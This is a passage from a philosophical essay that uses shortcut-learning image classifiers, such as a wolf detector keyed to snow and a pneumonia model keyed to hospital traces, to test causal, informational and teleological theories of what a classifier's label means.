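The standard disjunction problem involves causes that exclude each other. An animal can't be both a dog and a distant fox, and Roche and Sober explicitly assume this by setting the probability of X and Y together at zero. But a wolf and snow usually appear in the same picture.

With exclusive causes, the difference measure gives "X or Y" the score of X plus the score of Y. If both causes make the token more likely, both scores are positive, so the disjunction scores higher than either cause alone. A single cause can outscore the disjunction only if the other cause makes the token *less* likely than usual. Roche and Sober's example, which they use to show that the measure can solve the problem, meets this condition. In it, X always produces the token, while Y is present 65% of the time but produces the token on only 15% of those occasions. Y scores about −0.43,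 so the disjunction scores lower than X alone.

This is a strange description of a distant fox, because a distant fox presumably makes a dog belief more likely than no animal would. So in more ordinary cases, the measure would select "dog or distant fox".

In the standard form, the second cause in the wolf example has to be *snow without a wolf*, which is true of only 5 of the 200 images. If the label follows snow, all 5 are among the 100 labelled images, so this cause scores 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025. *Wolf* scores 0.45, and the disjunction of the two scores 0.475. "Wolf, or snow without a wolf" is true of the same images as "wolf or snow", so the standard list of candidates would lead to the disjunctive reading even though the label follows snow.

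That list leaves out snow. Snow covers both the 5 huskies on snow and the 95 wolves on snow, so it overlaps with *wolf* and is neither of the two exclusive causes nor their disjunction. When snow is added as a candidate, it has the highest score, 0.50. The dog example has no obvious counterpart to snow, because most of the dogs that people see are not standing beside foxes. A shortcut of this kind therefore adds proxy content as a third option, alongside the intended content and a disjunction.

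A closer precedent is a frog that snaps at flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses Fodor's version, in which flies and small, dark, moving things always go together where the frog lives. The frog's visual state could mean either one. Snapping at a small, dark, moving thing that isn't a fly is an error if the state means *fly*, but correct if it means *small, dark, moving thing*.

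Fodor's two candidates describe the same object, whereas the snow is separate from the wolf, so a researcher can replace the snow without changing the animal. This makes it easier to find out what triggers the label, though it doesn't settle which of those triggers the label represents.

### Snow or a light patch

The calculation favored snow because it assumed that the label follows snow exactly. But the classifier receives only pixels, so snow can affect the label only by changing the picture. In one plausible causal chain, a snowfall leaves snow on the ground, the snow produces a light patch at the bottom of the photograph, and the patch causes the label.

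Suppose 96 of the 100 images with snow have such a patch, and the other 4 lack one because they were taken at dusk. Suppose also that 4 of the 100 images without snow have a patch, because of pale sand or concrete, and that the classifier applies the label exactly when there is a patch. It then applies the label to 100 images. *Light patch* scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 and *snow* scores 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46, so *light patch* displaces *snow*, just as *snow* displaced *wolf*.

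Roche and Sober prove that this happens for any probabilities that meet two conditions. Each earlier link in the chain has to raise the probability of the later ones, and the nearer cause has to screen off the more distant one, meaning that once we know whether there is a patch, knowing whether there is snow tells us nothing more about the label. Under the second condition,

score of snow = score of patch × [Pr(snow | patch) − Pr(snow | no patch)].

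In the example this is 0.50 × (0.96 − 0.04) = 0.46. The difference in brackets is less than 1 unless snow and patches always occur together, so snow can at best tie with the patch. The snowfall is one step further back in the causal chain and would usually score even lower. The rule that squares the probabilities can sometimes favour the more distant cause, but here it gives the patch 0.75 and snow 0.67.

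One might reply that snow produces many different pixel patterns. Suppose a third of the snowy images trigger the label through a bright patch, a third through blue shadows and a third through a grainy texture, and none of these patterns occurs without snow. Each pattern then scores only about 0.17, while *snow* scores 0.50.

But the obvious defence against the distality problem brings back the disjunction problem. "One of the three patterns" also scores 0.50, and this disjunction would beat *snow* if a pattern sometimes appeared without snow and still triggered the label. Roche and Sober make a similar point about the many retinal images that a single kind of object can cause.

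Image classifiers are an especially clear case because their input pixels completely determine their output. The set of all pixel grids that a classifier labels "wolf" fits that label perfectly, so if the set counts as a candidate, nothing in the outside world can score higher. This is true of both a perfect wolf detector and one that relies on snow, so a light patch's high score is not by itself a sign of a shortcut.

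Whether the label follows snow or light patches still matters in practice. A developer who thinks it follows snow may expect the classifier to be safe in summer, but if it follows light patches, pale sand would trigger it. Photographs of sand, and of snow at dusk, could distinguish the two readings, just as photographs of huskies on snow distinguish *snow* from *wolf*.

### Which images should count

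These scores depend on the mix of images. Suppose someone tests the classifier that responds to light patches on another 200 photographs, taken at the coast, of which 96 show pale sand, 4 show snow and 100 show neither. A patch appears in every picture of sand or snow and in no others. *Light patch* still scores 0.50, but *sand* now scores 0.96 − 0.48 = 0.48 and *snow* only 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02. If the content has to be something in the outside world, the best candidate has changed from snow to sand, even though the network's weights have not changed.

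In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián make a related objection to theories that base content on statistical dependence. They argue that content shouldn't be determined by how common something happens to be, because then one could change what a frog's brain state means by killing some of the bees around it.

The training images are the least useful for choosing between the rival readings, because the target and the cue nearly always occur together in them. This is a problem for the view that only the training images count because they shaped the network. That view would, however, keep the label's content stable when the classifier moves to the coast.

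A high score also means less when the list of candidates is longer, because a researcher who scores enough internal states against enough properties will find some that match by accident. Landau and Keren report a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that larger models have more possible spurious correlations between their internal activity and properties of interest.

Artiga and Sebastián also argue that a state can be wrong more often than it is right. Their example is a predator that avoids both honeybees and droneflies, which are harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose the predator's brain state is at least as likely to occur for a dronefly as for a bee, and droneflies are more common. On the theories they criticise, the state can't represent bees. But if it represented droneflies, it would be hard to understand why the predator refuses harmless food.

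Artiga and Sebastián's reasoning could support the reading *wolf* even where most of the animals on snow are huskies and most "wolf" tokens are therefore false. That reasoning depends on what the predator's state is for, which no list of causes and probabilities includes. They therefore suggest that theories of function should supplement purely informational theories, or perhaps replace them.

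## What causal and informational theories say the label means

The purely probabilistic rules treat every cause of a label token alike, which makes it hard to count some tokens as mistakes. Three well-known causal theories single out certain causes. Fred Dretske chose the causes at work during learning, Dennis Stampe those at work in normal conditions, and Jerry Fodor those on which the other causes depend. All three were writing about thoughts, but their ideas can also be applied to the wolf classifier.

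### Dretske's learning period

Dretske (1983) summarises the theory of his 1981 book in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. On this theory, a signal carries the information that something is F if the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal and would be lower without it. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty.

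Dretske requires a probability of 1 because a lower threshold has odd results. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a wolf (probability 0.91) and that it is on snow (also 0.91), but not that it is a wolf on snow, since the probability of both together could be as low as 0.82. A gauge can meet the requirement even though its spring might break, because Dretske treats the spring's condition as fixed background. He calls such background conditions channel conditions and admits that the choice of them is partly pragmatic.

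Information in this sense can't be false, so Dretske needs a further step to explain mistakes. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and corrects the child's answers until some state in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. That information becomes the state's content. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state still has that content, so the child has a false belief.

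For the wolf classifier, the labelled training set takes the place of the teacher. If the classifier labelled all its training photographs correctly, each "wolf" token made it certain that the photograph showed a wolf and, since every training wolf stood on snow, that it showed snow. The learning period is therefore consistent with the label meaning either wolf or snow.

Dretske discusses a similar problem. All water contains oxygen, so every sample that teaches a child the concept *water* also carries information about oxygen. He proposes testing the child on things like rust and air, which contain oxygen but aren't water. If the child doesn't call them water, the child hasn't learned to respond to oxygen. On his view, which concept the child has learned depends on which properties of the signal cause the response.

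Conflict images are the same kind of test. The classifier's output depended on the snow rather than the animal, so it learned to respond to snow, or to an effect of snow on the picture. By Dretske's test, its label for the husky was therefore correct.

His distinction between lawful and accidental links supports the same conclusion. If all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, a state can carry the information that a thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. Wolves and snow appeared together in the training set only because the researchers chose the photographs that way. The link between a chest drain and a collapsed lung is less accidental, but a drain can stay in place after the lung has reinflated, so even a perfect drain detector would not carry the information that the lung is still collapsed.

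Waterbirds seems to give the opposite result, because the ordinarily trained network labelled even the waterbirds on land correctly in training. By the end of training, the label "waterbird" guaranteed that the image showed a waterbird but made a watery background only likely. If training fixed the label's content, the label means *waterbird*, and the network is mistaken whenever it later applies the label to a landbird on water.

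A developer would want this answer, but it depends on the network having memorised the exceptions, since the network did much worse on some kinds of new image. Dretske requires a lawful link that would also hold for other examples, and a memorised list of answers probably isn't one.

### Does a clear end to training help?

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, objects that learning has no principled end. People keep adjusting how they use a word, and there is no point at which practice ends and real use begins. Robert Cummins, in his chapter on Dretske, *Covariance III*, adds that learners seem to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it, so there may be no learning period of the kind Dretske needs.

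Classifiers largely avoid both objections, because developers stop the training algorithm and freeze the weights, and some networks reach 100% accuracy on their training images. But a classifier can have more than one learning period. The husky classifier used features from an earlier round of training on other photographs, and a developer could retrain the last layer next year. Someone would have to say which period gave the label its content.

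Fodor's main objection is about what *would* have happened during training. Suppose a trainee learns to produce a symbol R in situation S, and after training also produces R in a different situation, T. Dretske wants to count this later token of R as false. But if T had come up during training, the trainee would presumably have produced R then too. If we take that possibility into account, training linked R to "S or T", so the later token is true.

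Fodor's objection still applies even though a classifier's training has a clear end, because the weights are the same just before and just after that point. The classifier would have labelled a husky on snow "wolf" at either time. Fodor's argument normally implies that a label has a disjunctive meaning. But this classifier would also have labelled a wolf without snow "husky", so here the argument implies that "wolf" means *snow*, not *wolf or snow*.

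Fodor considers the reply, on Dretske's behalf, that the teacher would have corrected the response to T. He rejects it because it makes content depend on the teacher's intentions. Intentions are themselves about things, so a theory meant to explain how anything can be about anything else can't rely on them.

In machine learning, the correction is mechanical, and the formula for the loss doesn't include anyone's intentions. If the training set had included many huskies on snow with the label "husky", the algorithm would have reduced the classifier's reliance on snow. But the images would have had that label only because annotators understood the word and meant to apply it to huskies, so Fodor's objection still applies to the labeling step.

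The reply also makes what the network learned irrelevant to the label's meaning. Annotators would have corrected almost any mistake, so "wolf" would mean *wolf* even if the network's output were random. The label already had this derived meaning by convention.

### Normal conditions

Stampe (1977) gives the example of a tree stump. The rings represent the tree's age because a tree normally adds one ring a year. In a drought it may add none, and then the rings give the wrong age. On this view, a state's content depends on what causes it in normal conditions, and other causes can produce errors.

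It is unclear whether snow is a normal condition for a wolf detector. If normal conditions are those of the training photographs, a husky on snow is abnormal, so labeling it "wolf" could be an error. But snow accompanied every wolf in those photographs, so this definition doesn't rule out that the label means *snow*. Appealing to normal conditions works better for excluding rare interference, such as a drug or a blow to the head, than for excluding something that is always present.

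If normal conditions instead include all the places where wolves live, snow will often be missing, and the classifier will label many wolves "husky" under normal conditions. One could define normal conditions as snowy places without huskies, where the classifier does well, but the only reason to choose that definition would be to conclude that the label means *wolf*.

Fodor argues that we can usually tell what is normal for a device only because we know what it is for. A reading from a voltmeter with corroded terminals counts as wrong because people built the voltmeter to measure voltage. By contrast, the diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both the air temperature and the person's body temperature, and nothing makes one of these the thing the coin represents and the other a background condition.

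People could use the same classifier for different purposes. A biologist who surveys wolves in the Arctic in winter might regard snow as normal and a stray husky as the exception, but the owner of a sled-dog kennel would not. If their purposes determine what is normal, they also determine what the label means, and the theory again relies on derived meaning.

Agreeing on which conditions are normal would not be enough either. Fodor imagines insects that bore ring-like marks into a tree. Even if rings represent age in normal conditions, that gives no reason to think these abnormal marks represent age rather than the damage the insects did. Similarly, the label "wolf" might mean *wolf* in photographs of wild animals in winter without meaning *wolf* in a photograph of a sled dog.

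Fodor thinks purpose could connect the two cases. If some mechanism made rings to keep a calendar, a badly made ring would still be a wrong entry. Dretske also relied more on function in his later work.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor proposed a different solution in 1987 and revised it in 1990. Foxes sometimes cause dog thoughts, but only because dogs cause them and foxes can look like dogs. If dogs no longer caused these thoughts, foxes wouldn't either. But if people learned to tell foxes from dogs, foxes would stop causing dog thoughts and dogs would still cause them. On his account, the thought means *dog* because its link to foxes depends on its link to dogs, and not the other way round.

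As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a symbol means X if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
2. If anything else causes the symbol, that link depends on the link from X, but the link from X does not depend on it.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so breaking the link from X would break the others at once.

Suppose the husky classifier responds only to the pale area that snow makes in a photograph. In the table below, the first three changes are to the finished classifier or the photographs it receives, and the last two are to its history.

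| Change | Would wolves still trigger "wolf"? | Would snow still trigger "wolf"? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph wolves only where there is no snow | no | yes |
| Photograph snow only at dusk, when it looks dark | no | no |
| Remove the classifier's response to pale areas | no | no |
| Before training, never give wolf pictures the label "wolf" | no | no |
| Before training, collect only wolves without snow | probably | no |

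In the finished classifier, wolves trigger the label only when they appear with snow. Anything that stops snow from triggering the label also stops wolves from triggering it, but the first row shows that snow can still trigger the label when wolves no longer do. The wolf link depends on the snow link, so the label's content is *snow*.

The classifier's training history supports reading the label as *wolf*. Snow became a cue only because annotators gave the label "wolf" to pictures of wolves that happened to contain snow. With different pictures, the classifier might have learned to recognise wolves by their shape without ever responding to snow.

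The third condition rules out this historical argument. Fodor added it because of cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because they already salivated at food. The bell link depended on the food link in the past, but salivation doesn't mean *food*. Only how the links depend on each other now matters. If every wolf died tomorrow, or every annotator started using "wolf" for cats, the finished classifier would still respond to snow.

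Two classifiers with the same weights, used on the same kinds of scene, therefore have labels with the same content, even if one developer set out to detect wolves and the other snow. An auditor would not need the training records to find out what the label means. Retraining the last layer could also change the content immediately.

In the preceding chapter of his book, *Covariance II*, Cummins finds the restriction to the present ad hoc and gives an example in which history seems to matter. A tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that a girl called Broomhilda learns to catch them by practising on shrews. She has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognise one. Cummins says that her symbol still means *mouse*, so it is false when a shrew causes it. Like Broomhilda, the wolf classifier learned from a stand-in. However, she knows that mice work in the potion and shrews don't, whereas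 the classifier has no information about wolves apart from the pictures and labels.

### Which link to break

Cummins also questions how to test the dependence. Shrews make people think of mice because shrews look like mice. Teaching people to tell the two animals apart would break this link. Stopping anything that looks like a mouse from causing the thought would break it too, but would also stop mice from causing the thought.

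The mouse and shrew links each depend on the other if we always break the shared link, but neither does if we break the separate ones. Fodor gets the asymmetry he wants only by breaking the shared link to test mice and the separate link to test shrews. Cummins concedes he has no decisive objection to this, but doubts that such a contrived test explains why a thought means *mouse*.

This difficulty does not arise for the husky classifier. In the first two rows of the table, only the photographs change and the weights stay fixed. This rule alone is enough to show that the wolf link depends on the snow link.

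A classifier that has learned something about the target is harder to interpret. At the usual cut-off of 50%, the two-weight classifier from the earlier example labels an image "wolf" exactly when there is snow. But if we set its snow weight to zero, a wolf-like shape alone gives "wolf" a probability of 90%, and if we set only its shape weight to zero, snow alone gives it 95%. Neither feature's link to the label depends on the other's, so Fodor's theory counts the label's content as disjunctive, even though the classifier never applies the label without snow.

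If we leave the weights alone and replace the snow in the photographs with bare ground, wolves no longer trigger the label, and the theory again implies that the label means *snow*. So the theory gives different answers depending on whether we change the network or its input. The Waterbirds networks pose a similar complication because they recognised birds well against plain grey, so the link from waterbirds to the label held without the water.

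In the husky classifier, snow triggers the label only by making part of the picture pale, while pale sand could trigger it without any snow (second row of the table). By the same reasoning, the theory implies that the label's content is *pale area* rather than *snow*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem for dogs and the images they make on the retina, but calls it unrealistic to suppose that dogs affect us through only one kind of image. That assumption is much more realistic for a classifier that relies on one simple cue.

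Critics also ask why foxes should cause a brain state only because dogs do, unless it is because the state already means *dog*. If so, Fodor has assumed the meaning he set out to explain. This is less of a problem for *snow* or *pale area*, because we can use the pixels and weights to explain why one link depends on another without mentioning meaning.

### Being wrong in the same way every time

Each theory so far has tended to replace *wolf* with whatever the classifier responds to most reliably. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) argues that this is a general fault of theories that base content on causes or correlations. A test can reliably give the same results without measuring what it is supposed to measure, and Mendelovici argues that a mental state could likewise be reliably wrong.

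Mendelovici's main example is colour. Suppose that objects have no colours and merely reflect light in different ways. Our experience of a tomato as red would then always be false, even though it would always occur in the same circumstances. Seeing things as red would still be useful, since it could help a driver find a car in a car park. This constant error differs from the occasional mistakes in the disjunction problem, such as taking a fox for a dog.

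Suppose annotators who believe in ghosts label photographs "ghost" whenever they contain a certain kind of lens flare, and a classifier trained on these labels learns to detect the flare perfectly. If its label means *ghost*, every token of the label is false. On Dretske's theory the label can't mean *ghost*, because no ghost was present during the learning period. It means *flare*, so every token is true.

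Fodor's theory leads to the same result. Ghosts don't trigger the label in the actual world, but flares do, so the flare link doesn't depend on a ghost link. Fodor could reply that a law can hold without any instances, as with a law about what unicorns would cause. Mendelovici answers that this unused link would have to be more basic than the strong link that actually operates, and there is usually no reason to believe that. Nobody knows whether a real ghost would trigger the classifier. Fodor's 1990 version excludes the content *ghost* more directly, because it requires that whatever a label means has actually caused some of the label's tokens.

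Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, defends a theory based on evolutionary function, arguing that many cases of frequent error are no problem for it. For example, cockroaches run from sudden air movements, which usually don't come from a predator, so their internal alarm is probably false most of the time. A toad in a laboratory may spend its life snapping at food pellets as if they were prey.

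Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, accepts that the definition should require every such use of the representation to be false, not just most. Mendelovici also doubts that the cockroach's false alarms are reliable in the relevant sense, because many different things could set them off.

A wolf classifier at a sled-dog kennel is more like the toad. Snow triggers all its "wolf" tokens, and none of the animals is a wolf. Dretske's theory could count all of these tokens as false if training had given the label the content *wolf*, but the training data fitted the content *snow* just as well.

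Artiga agrees that the theory he defends rules out one kind of case, where a state's success depends on one property but the state represents another. He doesn't regard this as a fault, because any theory that gives sufficient conditions for content rules out cases that meet the conditions but lack the content. On his view, the objection merely restates the theory. Dretske and Fodor could give the same reply. The reply is fair, but it gives no independent reason to accept the conditions.

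Another reply is that the supposedly false states represent what they track, so colour experiences represent ways of reflecting light. Mendelovici responds that we have other evidence about content, including introspection, behaviour and the brain. For example, someone who finds a dictionary heavy may wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the moon. This suggests that they represent weight as belonging to the dictionary itself, although the feeling tracks its relation to the Earth.

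There is much less evidence of this kind for an image classifier. It can't report on its own experience, and if it only outputs a label, it draws no further conclusions that might show what the label means. The remaining evidence is its outputs for conflict images and its internal features, and the husky classifier's outputs suggest that the label means snow or a pale area. The case for reliable misrepresentation is therefore weaker for this classifier than for human colour vision, unless we count the English word its developers chose for the label as evidence.

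## What theories based on function and use say the label means

Causal theories tend to give a label whatever content best fits its actual triggers, which makes it hard to explain how a label could be regularly wrong. Theories based on function can explain regular error more easily. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we say it has failed. Similarly, if a classifier's state has the function of indicating wolves, it keeps that function when a husky triggers it, and that classification is an error no matter how often this happens.

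### The function of indicating

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of these theories define an item's function as whatever natural selection favoured items of its kind for doing. Learning can also create functions, which matters for classifiers because they did not evolve but were trained by an algorithm that kept the changes that reduced the loss. On Dretske's later theory, the simplest of the group, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

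Dretske saw a difficulty with this in 1986. Some ocean bacteria need water without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so steer them down to oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The bacteria's own magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured finding the mud *by means of* the field, much as the husky classifier found wolves by means of snow, so the history seems to support both descriptions of the function.

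Dretske's solution requires that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If any number of new signs could come to trigger a state, the state can't just represent a fixed list of signs. Philosophers dispute whether this works, and it wouldn't apply to a finished classifier, because its weights no longer change.

Fodor's frog raises the same difficulty. Every fly that its ancestors caught was also a small dark thing, so it is unclear whether they evolved to catch flies or small dark things. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, replies that selection is a causal process, and the flies helped the frogs survive because they were nutritious, not because they were small and dark. This rules out *small dark thing* but leaves both *fly* and *flying nutritious object*, and Shea accepts that the frog's state is indeterminate between them.

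Nothing in a classifier's training is a close counterpart to nutrition. The loss depends on whether the output matches the label someone attached to the photograph, not directly on the wolf or the snow.

### Producers and users

Philosophers who think functions determine content disagree about which functions matter. Karen Neander, whose theory Shea discusses, emphasises the mechanism that produces a state and what that mechanism can distinguish. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system is working properly, so Neander does not count its visual state as an error. She takes the state to mean something like *small dark moving thing*.

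The pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues relied partly on signs of which hospital an image came from. When such a model gives a high score to a healthy patient at Mount Sinai, the network is not malfunctioning. On a view like Neander's, the score therefore represents the features the network responds to, which would be hard to name but include traces of the hospital. The model also did better than chance within each hospital, so it must have responded to something besides the hospital.

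Ruth Millikan gives more weight to whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. For her, a state's content is roughly the condition that has to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that led to the consumer's survival. *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. The calls mean *leopard*, *eagle* and *snake* because those are the dangers the responses protect the monkeys from. The frog's state means roughly *frog food*, because only food makes snapping worthwhile.

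Suppose a hospital uses the pneumonia score to decide which patients a doctor sees first. This works when the patients with high scores have pneumonia, so the score means *pneumonia* and a high score for a healthy patient is an error. If someone instead connected the same network to a program that returns stray images to the right hospital's archive, the score would mean *Mount Sinai*, because that program succeeds when high-scoring images come from Mount Sinai. If nobody uses the model, as with most research models, it is unclear whether the score has a consumer.

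Neander objects that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. Snapping at a fly does the frog no good if the fly is infected or a crow is nearby, so the frog's state would have to mean *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics succeeds only if the pneumonia is bacterial. Millikan replies that a state can have content that specific only if its producer is sensitive to signs of those extra conditions, and the frog's visual system isn't. This reply is reasonable, but it makes content depend on the producer too.

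Paul Pietroski's objection is closer to the problem of shortcuts. He imagines creatures called kimu that acquire, through a mutation, a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorfs in the valley below. Pietroski thinks the state obviously means *red*, but on Millikan's theory it means something like *no snorfs this way*, even though the kimu can't detect snorfs.

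A similar case is the rule that ranked chest images by hospital alone and did well without using any information about the lungs. If doctors came to rely on it, a consumer-based theory would imply that its output means *pneumonia*. Shea accepts the corresponding result for the kimu and suggests that we resist it because we imagine them consciously seeing red. That can't explain any reluctance to say that the hospital rule represents pneumonia, because nobody imagines that the rule sees anything.

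### What training stabilised

Shea's own theory starts from the idea that correct representation helps explain why behaviour succeeds, and misrepresentation helps explain why it fails. A toad that moves to a place full of small, dark, inedible things will go hungry. If its state means only *small dark thing*, the toad has represented those things correctly, so misrepresentation can't explain why it goes hungry.

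The pneumonia model's poor results at a new hospital are a similar case. Reading its output as *pneumonia* explains why those results count as errors. If the output only ever meant *an image with these scanner traces*, the model might have been correct every time. But predicting which patients it will get wrong requires knowing about the scanner traces.

On Shea's theory, a system's task function is an outcome that it produces reliably in varied circumstances. The outcome must also have been stabilised by selection, learning from feedback or deliberate design, or help an organism persist. A state's content is the condition whose correlation with the state most directly explains how the system achieves that outcome. Shea's example is a frog that spawns in small pools, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants. But its spawning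 succeeds because there is water, and would succeed equally well in a pool elsewhere, so the frog's internal state represents water.

Training stabilised matching the pneumonia labels, and tracking the hospital was a means to that end, like the frog's use of pitcher plants. Most of the Mount Sinai images had negative labels, so training would have penalised a network that labelled all of them positive. Strictly, the output may mean *the radiologist's report mentions pneumonia*, because the Mount Sinai labels came from those reports.

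The husky classifier is harder to interpret, because snow matched the labels on its training photographs perfectly. Suppose a second developer wanted a snow detector and labelled the same photographs "snow" and "no snow". The photographs would fall into the same two groups, so the same training procedure would give the same numerical feedback and produce the same weights, whether the developer wanted to detect wolves or snow.

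The two cases differ only in why people sorted the photographs as they did. The first developer's labels depended on the animal, so a husky on snow would have received the label "husky". If we include this in the explanation of what training stabilised, the output means *wolf*. But the content then depends on the labellers' intentions, which was Fodor's objection to a similar defence of Dretske.

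Shea allows a designer's intentions to establish a function. Fodor's worry about circularity doesn't arise for a classifier, because people had thoughts before it existed. The drawback is that the meaning *wolf* is then derived from the designer's intentions.

### Meaning fixed from outside

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that the meaning of an AI system's output depends on its history and surroundings. They compare looking for meaning inside a network to looking for a banknote's value in its threads. They start from Saul Kripke's theory of names, on which "Paris" refers to Paris because of an original act of naming and a chain of later speakers, even if a speaker has false beliefs about the city.

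Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which rates people who apply for loans. SmartCredit has never taken part in an act of naming, so they propose that training gives its output a meaning instead. On their view, the output means *high risk* because the training procedure scored the program against cases that people had labelled as high or low risk.

They consider two ways to make this precise. The output could mean the property that all the cases with a given label share, or the property that the labeller intended to mark. If a programmer mistakenly labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, "high risk", the shared property is the disjunction *high risk or one of A, B and C*, while the intended property is *high risk*. For the husky classifier, the intended property is *wolf*. The shared property could be *wolf*, *snow* or the combination, because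 all the wolf photographs had both.

To choose between these theories, Cappelen and Dever ask which one would give the system's users the most knowledge. The answer can depend on the setting and on what users plan to do with the output. At a snowy kennel with many huskies, someone who reads "wolf" as *wolf* will form many false beliefs, whereas someone who reads it as *snow* will usually be right. Oddly, the principle could therefore favour reading the label as *snow* in exactly the places where the classifier fails at its intended task.

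Cappelen and Dever also discuss an alternative that does without content and treats a stop-sign detector's output as evidence that there is a stop sign. They reply that the detector responds to some complicated property of images, which they call S. Training shows only that S separated most of the positive examples from most of the negative ones. Engineers can make such detectors fail by changing an image in ways that people barely notice, so S and stop signs don't always occur together.

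This is a good reason not to assume that the output is reliable evidence. It less clearly favours a theory of content, because a label that means *stop sign* can be just as unreliable. Cappelen and Dever suspect that a full theory of when an output is good evidence would be close to a theory of content anyway.

### Looking inside the network

Other philosophers and researchers do look inside the network. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that neural networks probably don't have concepts, because a concept can be combined with many others and enriched by new connections. Instead they have functional concept proxies. These are substructures that play the same causal role as a concept in one set of tasks but fail to do so in some task outside it. (Boge's term is about what a structure *does*, so it differs from proxy content, which is about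 what a label *means*.)

The husky classifier fits this description. On photographs like those in its training set, something in it functions like the concept *wolf*, but a husky on snow shows that it is only a proxy. What counts as a proxy, however, depends on which tasks are chosen. The same structure also functions like the concept *snow* over a wider range of photographs, and presumably fails somewhere beyond that range, so it could be a proxy for both concepts. The definition is also very permissive. Boge allows that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for *person*. Boge's account describes the classifier's failure well, but it doesn't determine which reading of the label is correct.

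Another approach identifies what a state represents by its causal role. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, says that part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. A part that responds to snow fails this test for *wolf*, because it stays inactive for a wolf on grass. Freiesleben means "represents" in the sense that a variable in a physics equation represents mass, and makes no claim about minds. He also finds only weak evidence that single units in networks represent human concepts, so there may be no single unit that represents snow.

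Besides the possibility of misrepresentation, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* requires that a state representing a property carry information about it, and that the system use that information for its task. In the training photographs, the husky classifier's response to snow carried information about both snow and wolves, and the classifier used that response to sort the pictures. These two conditions therefore don't distinguish between the readings.

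If a network nearly always follows a simple procedure, it also follows some more complicated procedure exactly, and by that standard it never makes a mistake. To call an output an error, we have to prefer the simpler description even though it is less accurate. The paper suggests we might do so because the simpler description predicts more, or because a larger system treats the output as an error and corrects it. For the finished husky classifier, "responds to snow" is both simple and accurate, and nothing corrects its mistakes. If its developers regularly retrained it on the huskies it got wrong, there would be a better case that the label means *wolf*.

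Landau and Keren explain why agreement between networks can't replace this kind of analysis. They criticise the claim that large models are converging on a shared picture of reality, which is based on evidence that different models increasingly treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Two husky classifiers that both rely on snow would agree almost perfectly, but their agreement would not show whether either represents wolves. Landau and Keren recommend studying how later parts of a model use a state and how that state contributes to success or failure. They add that, on Shea's theory, training can give a state the necessary function without biological evolution.

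*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates several things that researchers mean by "representation". A state may carry information, it may carry useful information in a form that other parts of the system could use, or the system may use that information. If representing something only meant carrying information about it, a state could not misrepresent anything. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image may reach the wrong way for an object, although their visual system has as much information about its position as anyone else's.

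The Waterbirds networks had usable information about the bird and used it, although the background could outweigh it. So a network can have a state that represents the target, even by the strictest of these standards, while its label follows the cue.

### The word and the state behind it

Many of these disagreements are easier to handle if the printed word and the state that produces it can have different contents. On this two-level view, the word "wolf" means *wolf* by convention and is false of the husky, while the state that produces the word tracks snow. The table applies this view to three photographs that the classifier would label "wolf" if it responds to pale areas.

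| Photograph | The word "wolf" | The state, if it means *snow* | The state, if it means *pale area* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | true | true | true |
| Husky on snow | false | true | true |
| Husky on pale sand | false | false | true |

The two-level answer explains why it is natural to call the husky's label both a mistake and a correct response to snow. It also means that neither the word nor the state has to mean *wolf or snow*, so this classifier doesn't need the disjunctive reading.

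This answer works less well when the output depends on several things. The pneumonia model's score combined signs of the hospital with other features of the image, and the melanoma device responded to both melanomas and ink. In such cases the state behind the label doesn't track any one thing, so a disjunction may describe it better than a single cue. The answer also leaves the distality problem unsolved, as the photograph of pale sand shows. And a state can track snow without representing it, because it can depend on snow without having any content that could be false.

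Shea, by contrast, expects a system with several stages of processing to represent sensory features on the way to a category. The network's earlier states could then represent snow or scanner traces, while its output state represents the category and is sometimes wrong. On that view, when the husky classifier goes from *snow* to *wolf*, the network itself makes a mistake, and the English label is also false. Millikan would also deny that the state producing a useful label means only the cue. Cappelen and Dever would accept that the output means *wolf* but would object to looking for a second meaning in the network's computations.

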